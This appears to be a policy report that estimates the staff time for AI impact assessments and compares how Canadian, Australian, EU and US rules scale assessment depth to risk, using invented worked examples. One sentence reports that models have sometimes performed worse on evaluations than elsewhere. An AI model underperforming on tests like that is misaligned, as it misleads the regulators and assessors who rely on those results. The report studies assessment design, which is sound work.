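| Legal research | 16 |
| Writing the assessment | 20 |
| Independent review | 8 |
| Total | 200 |

At €50 an hour, the 200 hours of work would cost €10,000, a tenth of the software's licence fee. Discussion and writing together take 50 hours, a quarter of the total. A survey that measured only the time taken to complete the form would miss most of the other 150 hours.

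One person working full time could do 200 hours of work in under six weeks. The city would probably need about three months, because it has to wait for other people. The supplier might take six weeks to send its error rates, and the lawyers another four to answer. Not every family will answer the first call, and caseworkers can judge old files only when they have no urgent ones. The city could save weeks, with no extra work, by asking the supplier for its data on the first day instead of after the second meeting.

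The phone calls and the test with old files are the only tasks in the list that show what families do without the money and whether a flag changes a caseworker's judgement. They also take up half the hours, so a busy manager would probably cut them first. The city could instead halve them to 50 families and 50 files, which would save 50 hours but make the results less precise.

Cities that use the same software could share some of the work. Straatman and colleagues recommend that Dutch municipalities coordinate their assessments when they use the same algorithm. If ten cities commissioned the legal research together, each would pay for less than two of the 16 hours. They could also ask the supplier for one shared set of documents. Each city would still have to phone its own applicants and test its own caseworkers.

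### Environmental statements as an upper comparison

Environmental impact statements show how long an assessment can take. The White House Council on Environmental Quality found that the statements US agencies completed between 2010 and 2018 took 4.5 years on average, with a median of 3.5 years. A few very slow cases raised the average.

In 2023, Congress gave agencies two years to complete a full environmental impact statement and one year for the shorter document called an environmental assessment, though they can extend a deadline if they need to. A full statement may have up to 150 pages, or 300 if the project is extraordinarily complex. Appendices don't count towards the limit, so an agency can meet it by moving material into them.

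Few AI systems need an assessment that takes this long. A railway takes years to plan anyway and is hard to move once built, whereas the city can switch off its software and return to the lottery in a day. The supplier would also have replaced the software within 4.5 years, perhaps several times. Much of the time that environmental statements take is spent on redesigning projects, coordinating agencies and waiting for permits rather than on writing.

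The comparison fits better when a system is hard to reverse. If a national tax authority rebuilt all its procedures around one piece of software and dismissed the staff who knew the old procedures, two years of assessment might not be excessive.

### Do language models shorten the work?

None of the Australian, Dutch or Californian figures compares assessments written with and without a language model, so we need to look at the individual tasks.

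A model can save time on paperwork. The organisations that Blijden and colleagues interviewed complained that they had to enter similar facts in the IAMA, the privacy assessment and the national register of algorithms, each time in a slightly different form. A model can rewrite the facts for each form in minutes. It can also search legislation, extract dates from case files and write the code that compares error rates between groups, with a specialist checking the results.

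In the city's case, a model might cut the writing from 20 hours to 6, the legal research from 16 to 8, the comparison of error rates from 16 to 4 and the work on the 20 applications from 10 to 4. If it also took notes during the phone calls, those might need 40 hours instead of 50. The total would fall by a quarter, from 200 hours to 150. These are guesses, and better tools could save more. But the city would still wait as long for the supplier's data and for caseworkers with free time, so the assessment would still take nearly three months.

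Organisations could save far more time by letting the model answer the questions. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has moved in this direction. NPR, the American public broadcaster, reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of privacy and social risks. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision, with a list of risks and requirements. Previously, human reviewers had to approve most changes. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and people would still examine new and complex issues. According to NPR's documents, the company was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

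An immediate decision eliminates weeks of waiting, but its quality depends on answers from a product team that wants to launch. A model that reads only the questionnaire cannot detect that the city stops payments before a caseworker opens the file, unless someone has written it down. Relying on the questionnaire may be acceptable for low-risk changes, especially if people check a random sample of the decisions. But the Australian pilot suggests that teams new to AI may underestimate the risk of their own projects, and an automated review would then approve them in seconds.

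Language models could also make poor assessments harder to recognise. Blijden and colleagues could quickly spot the weak documents because those contained short answers and keywords. A language model can turn the same keywords into fluent paragraphs without adding any facts. A reviewer would then have to look for evidence, such as the number of files someone examined or the names of the groups they consulted, which takes longer than noticing a short answer.

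Dutch participants also valued the discussion more than the document. Straatman and colleagues found that sceptics changed their minds after hearing colleagues from other departments, and all the organisations in the later evaluation said the method had started a conversation about ethics. If a model wrote the answers and the team only approved them, the organisation would save perhaps 30 hours but lose that conversation. The city could instead have a model prepare the facts before the meeting, so the team can spend its five hours on the questions people disagree about.

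### Ranges by type of assessment

In this table, "measurement" includes times that participants reported themselves. Staff time in the Dutch pilots is the standard five hours multiplied by the number of people present.

| Type of assessment | Staff time | Elapsed time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short screening of a low-risk use, Australia | Not recorded | Usually under 5 working days | Measurement (Digital Transformation Agency) |
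| Longer assessment of a higher-risk use, Australia | Not recorded | 1 to 3 months | Guess, since no agency finished one |
| Dutch IAMA sessions | 15 to 100 hours | 1 week to 18 months for the whole process | Measurement (Straatman and colleagues; Blijden and colleagues) |
| New Dutch IAMA, 2026 | 20 to 35 hours, plus a lawyer's research | 2 to 4 weeks, with the recommended breaks | Official recommendation for the sessions (Gerards and colleagues) |
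| California risk assessment, only the work that the rule adds | About 108 hours | Not estimated | Official estimate (California Privacy Protection Agency) |
| Complete risk assessment, California | More than 108 hours | Months | Official estimate, without exact figures (Behnke and colleagues) |
| Yearly reviews and updates, California | 16 to 32 hours | Up to 45 days after a material change | Guess for the hours, from official cost estimates; legal limit for the days |
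| Thorough assessment of the city's welfare software | 150 to 200 hours | About 3 months | Guess |
| US environmental impact statement | Not recorded | 4.5 years on average, 2010–2018; limit of 2 years since 2023 | Measurement; legal limit |

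## How do existing rules tie the depth of assessment to impact?

Few organisations could spend 200 hours assessing every AI system they use, so most rules require deeper assessments only for some systems. Canada's government sorts systems by score, Australia's screens them and then rates their risk, and US environmental law has three levels of assessment. European lawmakers have relied on a list of sensitive uses and, for online platforms, the number of users.

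Two invented systems help to compare these designs. One is a government chatbot that tells five million people a year which web page or form they need. The other is a program that advises officials how many hours of home care to give 200 severely disabled people. A wrong answer from the chatbot usually costs someone a few minutes, while a wrong cut in night care could put someone in hospital. (The other worked figures in this section are invented too.)

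### Canada's four levels

A Canadian department's score determines its level, which in turn determines many of the safeguards. This table follows the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government amended in June 2025.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
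| Analysis of effects by gender and other traits | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Same as Level III |
| Human involvement | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A human makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Explanation | General, on a website | Individual, with every refusal | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
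| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

The deputy head is the department's most senior civil servant, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers. At every level, all departments must consult their lawyers, test for bias, monitor results and tell people how to challenge a decision.

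The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* suggests allowing one to three months for peer review. Reviewers examine the data, the model, fairness, privacy and security, and should normally have at least five years of relevant experience. They write one report at Levels II and III and at least two independent reports at Level IV. The department publishes the review or a summary before launch. Reviewers cannot stop a launch, but the department responds to their findings, and the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme considers the review and the response.

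The levels affect who checks and approves a system much more than what the department investigates. Apart from the analysis by gender and other traits, a team at Level IV answers the same 106 questions as a team at Level I. The directive also doesn't specify how good each safeguard must be. According to a transcript on openparliament.ca, a witness who had worked on the directive told parliament that departments wanted to know what standard they had to meet, but nobody had developed one.

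The Government of Canada's draft amendments, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), would have required departments to post a public notice, train staff and get an assistant deputy minister's approval even at Level I, the lowest level. A low rating would then save less work, so departments would have less reason to aim for one. The government's *Progress on AI in government* describes the amendments adopted in 2025 as strengthening senior accountability, testing and monitoring.

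None of this would apply to the chatbot, because the directive covers only systems that make or support administrative decisions, meaning those that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives a chatbot that directs clients to government websites as an example of a system outside the rules.

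The home-care program would be covered even if an official made every final decision. If it scored 80 of the 169 risk points (47%), it would be at Level II and could legally cut someone's care without a human decision. Eight more points (52%) would put it at Level III, where a human has to decide.

### Australia's screening and oversight

If an Australian agency's screening shows that the national policy doesn't cover a use, the agency may go ahead under existing privacy and security law but must check again after a material change. For covered uses, the inherent risk rating determines how closely senior people supervise the system.

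The Australian Government tells agencies to consider whether a board or senior executive should govern an AI use with a medium rating, and requires this governance for a high rating. For a high rating, agencies must also give the official accountable for AI the reasons for the rating, the planned safeguards and the risks that would remain. Once they decide to deploy, they report the use to the Digital Transformation Agency and review it at least every 12 months. The review must check whether the system works as intended and whether the assessment needs revision.

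A high rating therefore brings more senior oversight and more frequent checks. It does not by itself require outside experts, additional tests or interviews with the people affected. A board could ask for these, but a busy one might read only the summary.

The home-care program should get a high rating because of what a mistake could do to one person, so a board or executive would supervise it even though it affects only 200 people. If the chatbot were within the policy's scope and had a low rating, the agency would have to assess and monitor it but would not need to involve a board.

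### Three sizes of environmental review

Under NEPA, the US law on environmental assessment, the size of the study depends on the expected impact. Agencies draw up categorical exclusions, which waive detailed study for types of action that normally have no significant effect, such as routine building maintenance. An exclusion doesn't apply in extraordinary circumstances, for example if the work would disturb an endangered species.

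If no exclusion fits and the effects are uncertain or probably minor, the agency writes an environmental assessment, which Congress limited to 75 pages in 2023, to determine whether the effects would be significant. If they would not be, the agency issues a "finding of no significant impact" and can go ahead. Otherwise it must write a full environmental impact statement. The White House Council on Environmental Quality has estimated that about 95% of reviews are exclusions and fewer than 1% are full statements.

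An AI law could copy NEPA's structure, even though NEPA was not written for software that makes decisions about people. Lawmakers could exclude tools that only direct people to published information, but not those that also give advice about something like the deadline for an asylum appeal. The chatbot would need no assessment. The home-care program would get a short one, which would probably show that a longer one was necessary.

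An agency can sometimes avoid the full statement by promising safeguards. In the home-care case, it might promise that a nurse will visit before any cut and argue that the remaining risk is no longer significant. This can improve a project early and save months of work, but it works only if the visits take place. The agency should therefore have to record how many visits it made and reopen the assessment if it missed some.

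### Lists of uses and counts of users

Under the EU's AI Act, the duty to assess a system depends on whether its use appears in Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, gives recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement as examples. The home-care program would need a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) because, like the city's welfare software, it helps a public authority decide on essential benefits. The chatbot would need only a notice that users are dealing with a machine.

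A list is quick to apply, and an organisation can't avoid it by scoring two points lower. But Article 27 has no tiers, so a public body has to cover the same six elements for a system that affects 200 home-care clients as for one that affects two million claimants of a national benefit. The body also decides how much evidence to collect.

Article 6 makes an exception for a listed system if the company that supplies it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The company has to document its reasons. It can't use the exception if the system profiles people, which the home-care program does when it evaluates their health.

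The most detailed proposal for combining lists with scores is the European Law Institute's *Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (2022). The institute is an independent association of lawyers, and its rules are a template for legislators with no legal force. They cover public authorities and sort systems in three ways:

- Authorities would always have to assess the systems in Annex 1. The institute suggests facial recognition, some predictive policing and decisions on social security as candidates.
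- They would never have to assess the systems in Annex 2, either because the risks are well known and easy to manage or because the use is unsuitable for public scrutiny, mainly in national security.
- They would screen everything else with a mostly multiple-choice questionnaire modelled on Canada's. The result would be low, substantial or high risk.

The institute left both lists empty because it thought elected legislators should fill them. That is reasonable, but it postpones the hardest decision. A government could adopt the rules and still exempt some of the most harmful uses by putting every police system in Annex 2 for security reasons.

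At substantial risk, the authority would write a report on the system's purpose, performance, effects, safeguards, alternatives and legality. At high risk, an independent expert board would also audit the report, with access to the source code and the training and test data. The public would then have at least 30 days to comment. The authority would have to consider the board's and the public's comments and publish a reasoned final opinion. It could still deploy the system after a critical audit, since the institute did not intend the assessment as a licence. In an emergency, it could sometimes deploy first and assess immediately afterwards.

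These layers would add evidence as well as supervision. The experts could test the home-care program, and the 200 people or their families could describe what happens when nobody comes at night.

The sample screening questions show how hard it is to choose weights. An irreversible effect adds three points or more, while an earlier assessment of the same system by another authority subtracts ten. The institute reasons that a widely used system poses less risk. That makes sense if the first assessment was good, because its findings can be reused. But if the first authority missed a fault, each later user would get a lower score for a program that was harming more and more people. The institute offers these values only as examples, and a legislator could allow the deduction only when an outside expert had checked the earlier assessment.

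The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) instead uses reach, applying its strictest duties to online platforms and search engines with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Every year, these companies have to assess how their services could spread illegal content or harm fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. They also have to reduce the risks and pay for an independent audit. A platform just below the threshold has none of these duties, even if it is much more dangerous than one just above it.

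Companies dispute how their users are counted. Zalando, a fashion retailer, argued that only about 30 million of its 83 million users counted, because the others had not been exposed to offers from outside sellers. The EU's General Court rejected this in September 2025 because Zalando could not show which users had been exposed to those offers and which had not.

Neither invented system would fall under the DSA. The chatbot is not a platform and has too few users, and the home-care program would not be covered at any size.

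| Rules | Chatbot, five million users | Home-care program, 200 people |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Outside the rules | Questionnaire, then the safeguards for its level |
| Australia's policy | Screening, and an assessment if within scope | Assessment, senior oversight and yearly review |
| NEPA's tiers, if copied for AI | Excluded | Short assessment, then probably a full one |
| EU AI Act | Notice only | FRIA with six elements |
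| European Law Institute | Exempt, or screened as low risk | Report, then audit and public consultation if high risk |
| Digital Services Act | Not covered | Not covered |

Most of these rules take into account what a system helps to decide, so the home-care program gets an assessment despite its small reach. They are less effective at catching a small error rate in a system that very many people use. If the chatbot gave one user in a thousand an answer that made them miss a benefit, 5,000 people a year would lose money, 25 times the number of people in the home-care program. The Government of Canada encourages departments to consider following the directive voluntarily for systems it doesn't cover. For the chatbot, a modest check could be enough, since a random sample of 3,000 past answers would have a 95% chance of containing at least one such error.

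### The team that wants the system rates it

Canadian and Australian agencies rate their own systems, and in the EU the supplier decides whether it can use the exception to Annex III. All of them have a reason to prefer a low rating. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system in Employment Insurance lists a raw score of 30, which put the system at Level I. The department therefore needed no peer review or public notice, and the system could make decisions without direct human involvement. The rating may well be right, but it removed the requirement for an outside review that could have confirmed it.

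Underrating can also be an honest mistake, as the Australian pilot suggested. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* warns that people can misread scores or get them wrong, especially if the tool comes with little documentation or guidance.

Publishing the questionnaire only partly helps outsiders check an assessment. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) examines the published assessment of the software that sorts Canadian visa applications. Only nine of the assessment's 65 risk questions ask for a long explanation, so the document contains little about the people affected or how the department works. Readers can recalculate the score, but they can't tell whether the department's answers are right.

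Evidence from other kinds of government assessment is also discouraging. The Scottish Government's literature review, *Impact assessment in governments*, found that governments carry out many assessments but often do limited ones, or none, for the policies that most need them. Much of the literature it covers is old, and the review notes that academics find it easier to criticise than to praise.

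Canada's main remedy is to have peer reviewers confirm the level first. The Government of Canada tells them not to continue until the department has dealt with any discrepancies that require a new questionnaire. This could catch a Level III system that a department has rated as Level II, but not one rated as Level I, because Level I systems get no peer review.

Random checks would help close that gap. Suppose a government has 40 systems at Level I, and eight of them belong at a higher level. If reviewers examined ten of the 40 at random, they would expect to find two of the eight and would have about an 8% chance of finding none. The checks would also discourage departments from deliberately underrating their systems, since they wouldn't know in advance which ones reviewers would pick.

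In Canada, the department chooses the reviewer and may also pay them. The guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest, recommends experts from outside the department, and warns against two departments reviewing each other's work. The European Law Institute proposes that a separate supervisory authority, rather than the authority being assessed, appoint the expert board and exclude anyone with ties to the user, the supplier or the provider of the data.

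The institute would also make low ratings easier to challenge. Authorities would publish their screening answers within two weeks. The home-care clients would quickly notice if the agency had answered that a cut in care was "easily reversible", even though they might not be able to judge the code. People with a sufficient interest could complain that an authority had not done a proper assessment, and would normally get a decision within three months. If the authority ignored a recommendation, the supervisor could go to court or order the authority to stop using the system.

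The Government of Canada's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* recommends that the responsible assistant deputy minister approve a summary of how the system meets the directive and send it to the Treasury Board Secretariat before launch. A senior official who is answerable for the summary may ask harder questions. But that official also runs the programme that would use the system, so this approval can't replace an independent check.

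### Scores just below a threshold

Any sharp threshold gives organisations a reason to stay just under it. French companies, for example, cluster at 49 employees because many legal duties start at 50. On Canada's 169-point scale, the incentive would be to score just below 43, 85 or 127.

It is unclear whether Canadian departments' scores cluster just below the boundaries. A researcher could check by comparing the number of published scores just below each boundary with the number just above. A small sample would be weak evidence. If six of eight scores near a boundary were below it, chance alone would produce at least that large a majority about one time in seven. Chance would be very unlikely to put 30 or more out of 40 below it.

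Clustering wouldn't prove cheating either. A department that scored 88 points might have added real safeguards to earn the 15% deduction and reach Level II, as the scoring rules allow. The researcher would have to compare the questionnaire from the design stage with the one from just before launch to see which answers changed. Added safeguards would make the system safer, but if the department had only changed "difficult to reverse" to "likely reversible", that change would need an explanation.

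Smaller steps between levels would weaken a department's incentive to lower its score to stay under a boundary. At present, moving from Level II to Level III adds both a human decision and the deputy head's approval. If peer reviewers could recommend a human decision for any Level II system within five points of the boundary, the department would gain little by scoring just below it.

### Split projects and growing pilots

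A department can also lower a system's rating by assessing its parts separately. The home-care program might consist of one tool that summarises medical records and another that converts the summary into hours of care. On their own, the tools might score 38 and 41 points, both Level I, but together they might score 70, which is Level II and requires peer review.

The Canadian rules deal with part of this problem. They cover any tool that contributes to a decision at any point, so the department can't exempt the summariser because it makes no decisions itself. But each tool could still get a low score if assessed separately. In similar cases, US highway agencies give a section of road its own environmental review only if it would be useful without the other sections. The department could apply the same test by asking whether it would still buy the summariser if it dropped the second tool.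 If not, it should assess them together.

Sometimes it is better to assess the parts of a system separately. In San José, California, a pilot used camera images to train software to detect potholes, illegal dumping, tents and vehicles that people lived in. Data & Society's *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* describes the fierce public reaction. The research institute had already been working with the city's privacy office on a process for community organisations to respond to the pilot and influence its scope. Detecting potholes might not harm a homeless person, while a map of tents could lead to an eviction. A single average rating would be too high for pothole detection and too low for tent detection. A city could approve the pothole detection and hold back the rest for a longer assessment, if it also prevented the software from recording tents.

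Pilots create a similar risk because they start small. An agency might try the home-care program on 20 people in one district, find no serious problem, and gradually extend it to all 200. If one person in 50 suffers serious harm, a trial with 20 people has a 67% chance of including no such case. By the time the agency notices the harm, it may have retrained its staff and cancelled the old procedure.

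The Canadian directive covers a pilot as soon as its output contributes to decisions about real clients, but it exempts tests on sample data so that researchers can experiment without filling in forms. US agencies may exempt small, time-limited pilots from the rules for high-impact AI. A sensible exemption would set a maximum number of people and an end date, after which the pilot would stop unless the agency had finished a full assessment.

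### When a new assessment is due

An assessment describes a system at one moment, so most rules require another look after certain events, after a fixed time, or both.

| Rules | Events | Schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Changes to the system's functions or scope | Set by the department |
| Australia's policy | Material change in scope, usage or operation | At least every 12 months for high-risk uses |
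| European Law Institute | Signs of serious unforeseen harm, including after changes to the system, its setting or its staff | After six months, then every two years |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | A change in one of the six elements, in the deployer's judgement | None |
| Digital Services Act | Before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks | Every year |

The Government of Canada gives the most specific examples of when a change requires a new assessment. A department must complete the questionnaire again if it upgrades the system's analytical capabilities, applies the system to a different group of clients or uses it for another service. It doesn't have to do so for routine maintenance, security patches, a move to cloud servers, or retraining that does not significantly affect how the system works. Extending the home-care program from adults to children would therefore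 require a new assessment.

Reviews triggered by events and reviews held on a schedule catch different problems. A yearly review may come eleven months after a harmful update. But a rule that relies only on events can miss harm that develops without any obvious change, for example if officials gradually stop questioning the program's advice. The European Law Institute's review after six months is useful because by then the agency has real complaints and decisions to examine. The Government of Canada's 2024 draft would have required departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and times when staff overrode a system, and to use those records to correct problems.

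Small changes can also add up to a significant one without any of them triggering a new assessment. Suppose the home-care program recommends cuts for 10% of clients, and each monthly retraining raises the share by one percentage point. No single update looks important, but after ten months the program would recommend cuts for 20% of clients, or 40 people instead of 20. The agency can prevent this by comparing each new version with the one it originally assessed and starting a new assessment once the difference passes a limit it set before launch.

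## How much assessment is enough?

Rules with levels determine which systems get a longer assessment, but an assessor can't learn from them whether to phone 50 families or 500. Law and economics each offer an answer. Under the legal principle of proportionality, the burden of a measure must fit what it achieves. Economists compare the cost of more information with the losses it could prevent, and call the result the value of information. Both approaches favour starting with cheap checks and going further only for a reason. The economic one is more exact, but taken alone it gives bad answers for catastrophes and for severe harm to a few people. (The figures about the city and the other worked examples are again invented.)

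### Suitable, necessary and balanced

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate whether those models could cause large-scale harm. Regulators could demand more or less thorough evaluations, but EU law requires their demands to be suitable, necessary and balanced. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) works out what these conditions mean for tests of AI models. The article grew out of a workshop that the EU's AI Office held in April 2025, according to the European Commission (2026). Many of its authors work at the AI Office, so they are discussing limits on their own institution, though they write in a personal capacity.

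An evaluation is suitable if it reveals at least a minimum amount about the risk in question. It should reflect real conditions, relate to that specific risk and follow sound measurement practice. It should also be able to detect a change in the model's ability, which is impossible if all models get full marks or all get zero.

An evaluation is necessary if no less burdensome evaluation would reveal as much. Burden includes staff time, computing, and intrusion, such as when a provider has to give access to sensitive parts of its model or interrupt its service.

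The last condition, balance, fails if the burden clearly outweighs what the evaluation reveals. A regulator can consider how dangerous the model seems, how certain that estimate is and how large the provider is. Mougan and colleagues would also consider how far the provider created its own constraints. For example, a company that announced a launch date too early would have a weak case for a shorter test.

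The principle binds public authorities when they impose duties on others, but the city can use the same three conditions to plan its own work. Suppose that it wants to know whether stopped payments push families into debt, and has five ways to find out:

| Option | Staff hours | Chance of discovering the debts |
|---|---|---|
| Read the supplier's documents | 10 | 5% |
| Phone 50 families | 25 | 40% |
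| Phone 100 families | 50 | 60% |
| Visit 50 families at home | 100 | 60% |
| Phone 100 families and read their bank statements | 150 | 65% |

If the city sets the minimum at 20%, reading the documents is unsuitable. The home visits are unnecessary, because 100 phone calls reveal as much in half the time. Reading bank statements adds five percentage points, but it takes 100 more hours and intrudes on 100 families' finances, which looks clearly excessive. That leaves a choice between 50 and 100 calls.

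Mougan and colleagues show the same reasoning on a chart of burden against effectiveness. Each method appears as a curve, and each point on the curve is a version of the method run with more or fewer samples. The necessary evaluations lie along the outer edge, where testers can't learn more without a greater burden, and balancing burden against effectiveness means picking a point on that edge.

Their worked case concerns a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three published methods of testing for this ability:

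- HonestCyberEval shows the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. It is cheap to set up and run. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in reality, but a model that passes may still be harmless.
- BountyBench comes closer to the conditions in which security experts work and covers more kinds of task, so it can distinguish between different ways of failing. Testers have to set up and coordinate several systems.
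- CyberGym covers the most flaws and the greatest variety, from discovery to exploitation, which makes its results statistically stronger. It appears to be the most expensive.

All three methods can be necessary, because each has versions that neither of the others can match with less burden. A regulator might require HonestCyberEval first and move to BountyBench or CyberGym if there were signs of higher risk. More generally, Mougan and colleagues recommend going deeper when a less burdensome test is inconclusive, has become too easy to be informative, or gives a worrying result. Testers continue until they are confident enough in their estimate of the risk.

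A quick first test saves work only if assessors can trust a failing result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that models in experiments have sometimes performed worse on evaluations than elsewhere. A regulator who already expects a model to pass the quick test can skip it.

The legal approach's main weakness is that its chart has no units. Mougan and colleagues compare the three cyber methods in words, without measured hours or computing costs, and acknowledge that the final choice requires a value judgement. Proportionality can rule out the home visits, but it doesn't settle whether 100 calls are better than 50.

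A law that avoids this judgement can make matters worse. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, argue that this duty has no clear end. They give the example of medical devices, where the Commission had insisted that manufacturers disregard cost. The bodies that certify devices reported that they no longer knew where risk reduction could stop, and some consultants advised clients to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's wording, which allowed for what is reasonable, because companies would then have to defend their limits openly. Their paper is about reducing risk rather than assessing it, but an order to assess a system "as fully as possible" would create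 the same incentive to hide where the work stopped.

### What information is worth

Health economists use value-of-information analysis to decide whether a medical treatment needs another trial. *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, 2020) explains that a decision made with incomplete evidence may be wrong, and that a study is worth the loss it is expected to prevent by making a wrong decision less likely. The study's expected net benefit is that value minus the cost of the study, and if it is negative, the study isn't worth doing.

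Suppose the welfare software would save the city €80,000 in its first year after the licence fee, but has a one in four chance of a flaw that would cause €200,000 of harm. If the city launches now, it can expect to gain €80,000 − €50,000 = €30,000. If it could first learn for certain whether the flaw existed, it would launch only when there was none, and could expect to gain 0.75 × €80,000 = €60,000. Perfect information is therefore worth €60,000 − €30,000 = €30,000, and any study that costs more than that would lose the city money on average.

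Information is worth nothing if it can't change the decision. If the flaw would cause only €60,000 of harm and nobody could repair it, the city would gain more than it lost by launching, even if it knew about the flaw. It would then have no economic reason to look for the flaw, though the families might disagree.

Most real flaws can be repaired, so the practical question is how long to search. Let *L* be the expected loss if nobody searches: the probability of a serious flaw multiplied by the harm it would do. An hour of assessment costs €100, including lawyers and outside specialists. Suppose that the chance of catching the flaw within *h* hours is

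1 − exp(−*h*/100)

This means that each hour catches about 1% of what the earlier hours missed. The chance is 63% after 100 hours and 86% after 200. If the city can repair whatever it catches, the expected loss that remains after *h* hours is

*L* × exp(−*h*/100)

One more hour reduces this by about (*L*/100) × exp(−*h*/100). The search should continue until that reduction has fallen to €100, the cost of the hour. Solving for *h* gives

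*h* = 100 × ln(*L*/10,000)

| Expected loss without assessment | Best effort | Cost | Chance of catching the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10,000 | 0 hours | €0 | 0% |
| €100,000 | 230 hours | €23,000 | 90% |
| €1,000,000 | 461 hours | €46,100 | 99% |
| €10,000,000 | 691 hours | €69,100 | 99.9% |

The effort rises with the stakes, but much less than proportionally. Making the loss ten times larger always adds 230 hours, and doubling it adds 69. The assessment costs 23% of the expected loss in the second row and less than 1% in the last. In this model, that share peaks at 37%, when the expected loss is about €27,000.

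The assessor might estimate that the welfare software could drive 210 households a year to borrow or miss rent, at a cost of €1,500 each, or €315,000 in total. If the chance of this is one in three, the expected loss is €105,000 and the best amount of effort is 235 hours. That is close to the 200 hours the city's list of tasks added up to, but the match proves little because the figure of 1% caught per hour is invented.

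Changing that number makes a large difference. If the flaw is ten times harder to find, so that an hour catches only 0.1% of what remains, the best effort for an expected loss of €1,000,000 rises from 461 hours to about 2,300. For an expected loss of €100,000, it falls from 230 hours to zero, because even the first hour would prevent only €100 of loss.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows a similar pattern for tests in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave. It calculates how many tests without a single failure a regulator should require before release. In the main example, the regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts out thinking the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. An unsafe model misbehaves twice as often as a safe one. If the unsafe model misbehaves once in 100 tests,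 the regulator needs 915 tests without a failure. The number rises to 9,204 if it misbehaves once in 1,000 tests, and to 92,097 if it misbehaves once in 10,000.

The number of tests needed rises in proportion to the rarity of the failure, but much more slowly with the stakes. By Kaur's formula, a regulator who considered an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay would need 915 clean results, while one who considered it 1,000 times as bad would need about 1,370.

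### The cost of waiting

What people lose while they wait for an assessment also counts against it. The clearest figures come from chemical safety. In *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs*, Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022) compare two ways to test a hypothetical chemical to which 350 million people are exposed. The quick test takes one year and costs $5,000, while the more precise one takes five years and costs $5 million.

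When little was known about the chemical and the regulator weighed health against the cost of controls, the quick test reduced the expected cost to society by about $7 billion. The precise test increased it by $2.3 billion, because people remained exposed for four more years. When somewhat more was known at the start, the precise test was also worthwhile. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Value of Information (VOI) Case Study on ETAP* reached a similar conclusion about a real method. It found that an assessment based on a five-day animal study was preferable to one based on a two-year study in most scenarios. The agency developed the faster method, so it had an interest in that result.

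These findings don't carry over directly to a new AI system. A chemical already on the market does harm while it is being tested, but delaying new software for an assessment postpones its harms as well as its benefits. Delay is most harmful when the existing method is worse than the software, as the city's lottery is in some respects.

The city can add this cost to its calculation. Delay loses it €80,000 a year in savings, or about €1,500 a week. The 200 hours of work would be spread over three months, at roughly 15 hours a week, so each hour of assessment adds about €100 in lost savings. That doubles the cost of an hour to €200 and, for an expected loss of €100,000, reduces the best amount of assessment from 230 hours to 161. If the same work took fewer weeks, each hour would cost less and the city could justify more of them.

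### Where the calculation fails

The formula requires an expected loss, which nobody knows before doing some of the assessment. A short screening solves much of this problem. For example, a ministry might have 100 systems, 90 with an expected loss of €1,000 each and ten with an expected loss of €1,000,000 each. If it can't tell them apart, the formula gives each system 231 hours, and the total cost, including remaining losses, is about €3.3 million. If ten hours of screening per system identified the ten high-loss systems, the ministry could spend 461 hours on each of those and none on the rest. The total would fall to about €750,000. Even if the screening missed one of the ten, the total would be only €1.7 million.

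Overestimating the loss is also less damaging than underestimating it. An assessor who puts the loss at €1,000,000 when it is really €100,000 works 230 hours too many and wastes about €14,000. One who makes the opposite mistake stops 230 hours too early, at an expected cost of €67,000. When the estimate is very uncertain, doing too much assessment is therefore cheaper than doing too little.

The formula also wrongly treats all hours alike, since some flaws will never show up with the method in use. No software test would reveal the city's stop on payments, for example. If desk research can reveal at most 60% of the possible flaws, no amount of it will reduce an expected loss of €1,000,000 below €400,000. Fifty hours of phone calls that caught half of the remaining flaws would reduce the expected loss by another €200,000, at a cost of €5,000.

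Kaur calculates how much a better method can help. Suppose a skilled tester can make 90% of unsafe models misbehave but only 10% of acceptable ones. If this tester tries and fails, that result is as reassuring as about 4,400 clean results from a fixed list of prompts, assuming unsafe models fail one prompt in 1,000. These percentages are illustrative, and few testers know their own, but they show why an assessor who has found nothing after 200 hours should consider changing the method before adding another 200.

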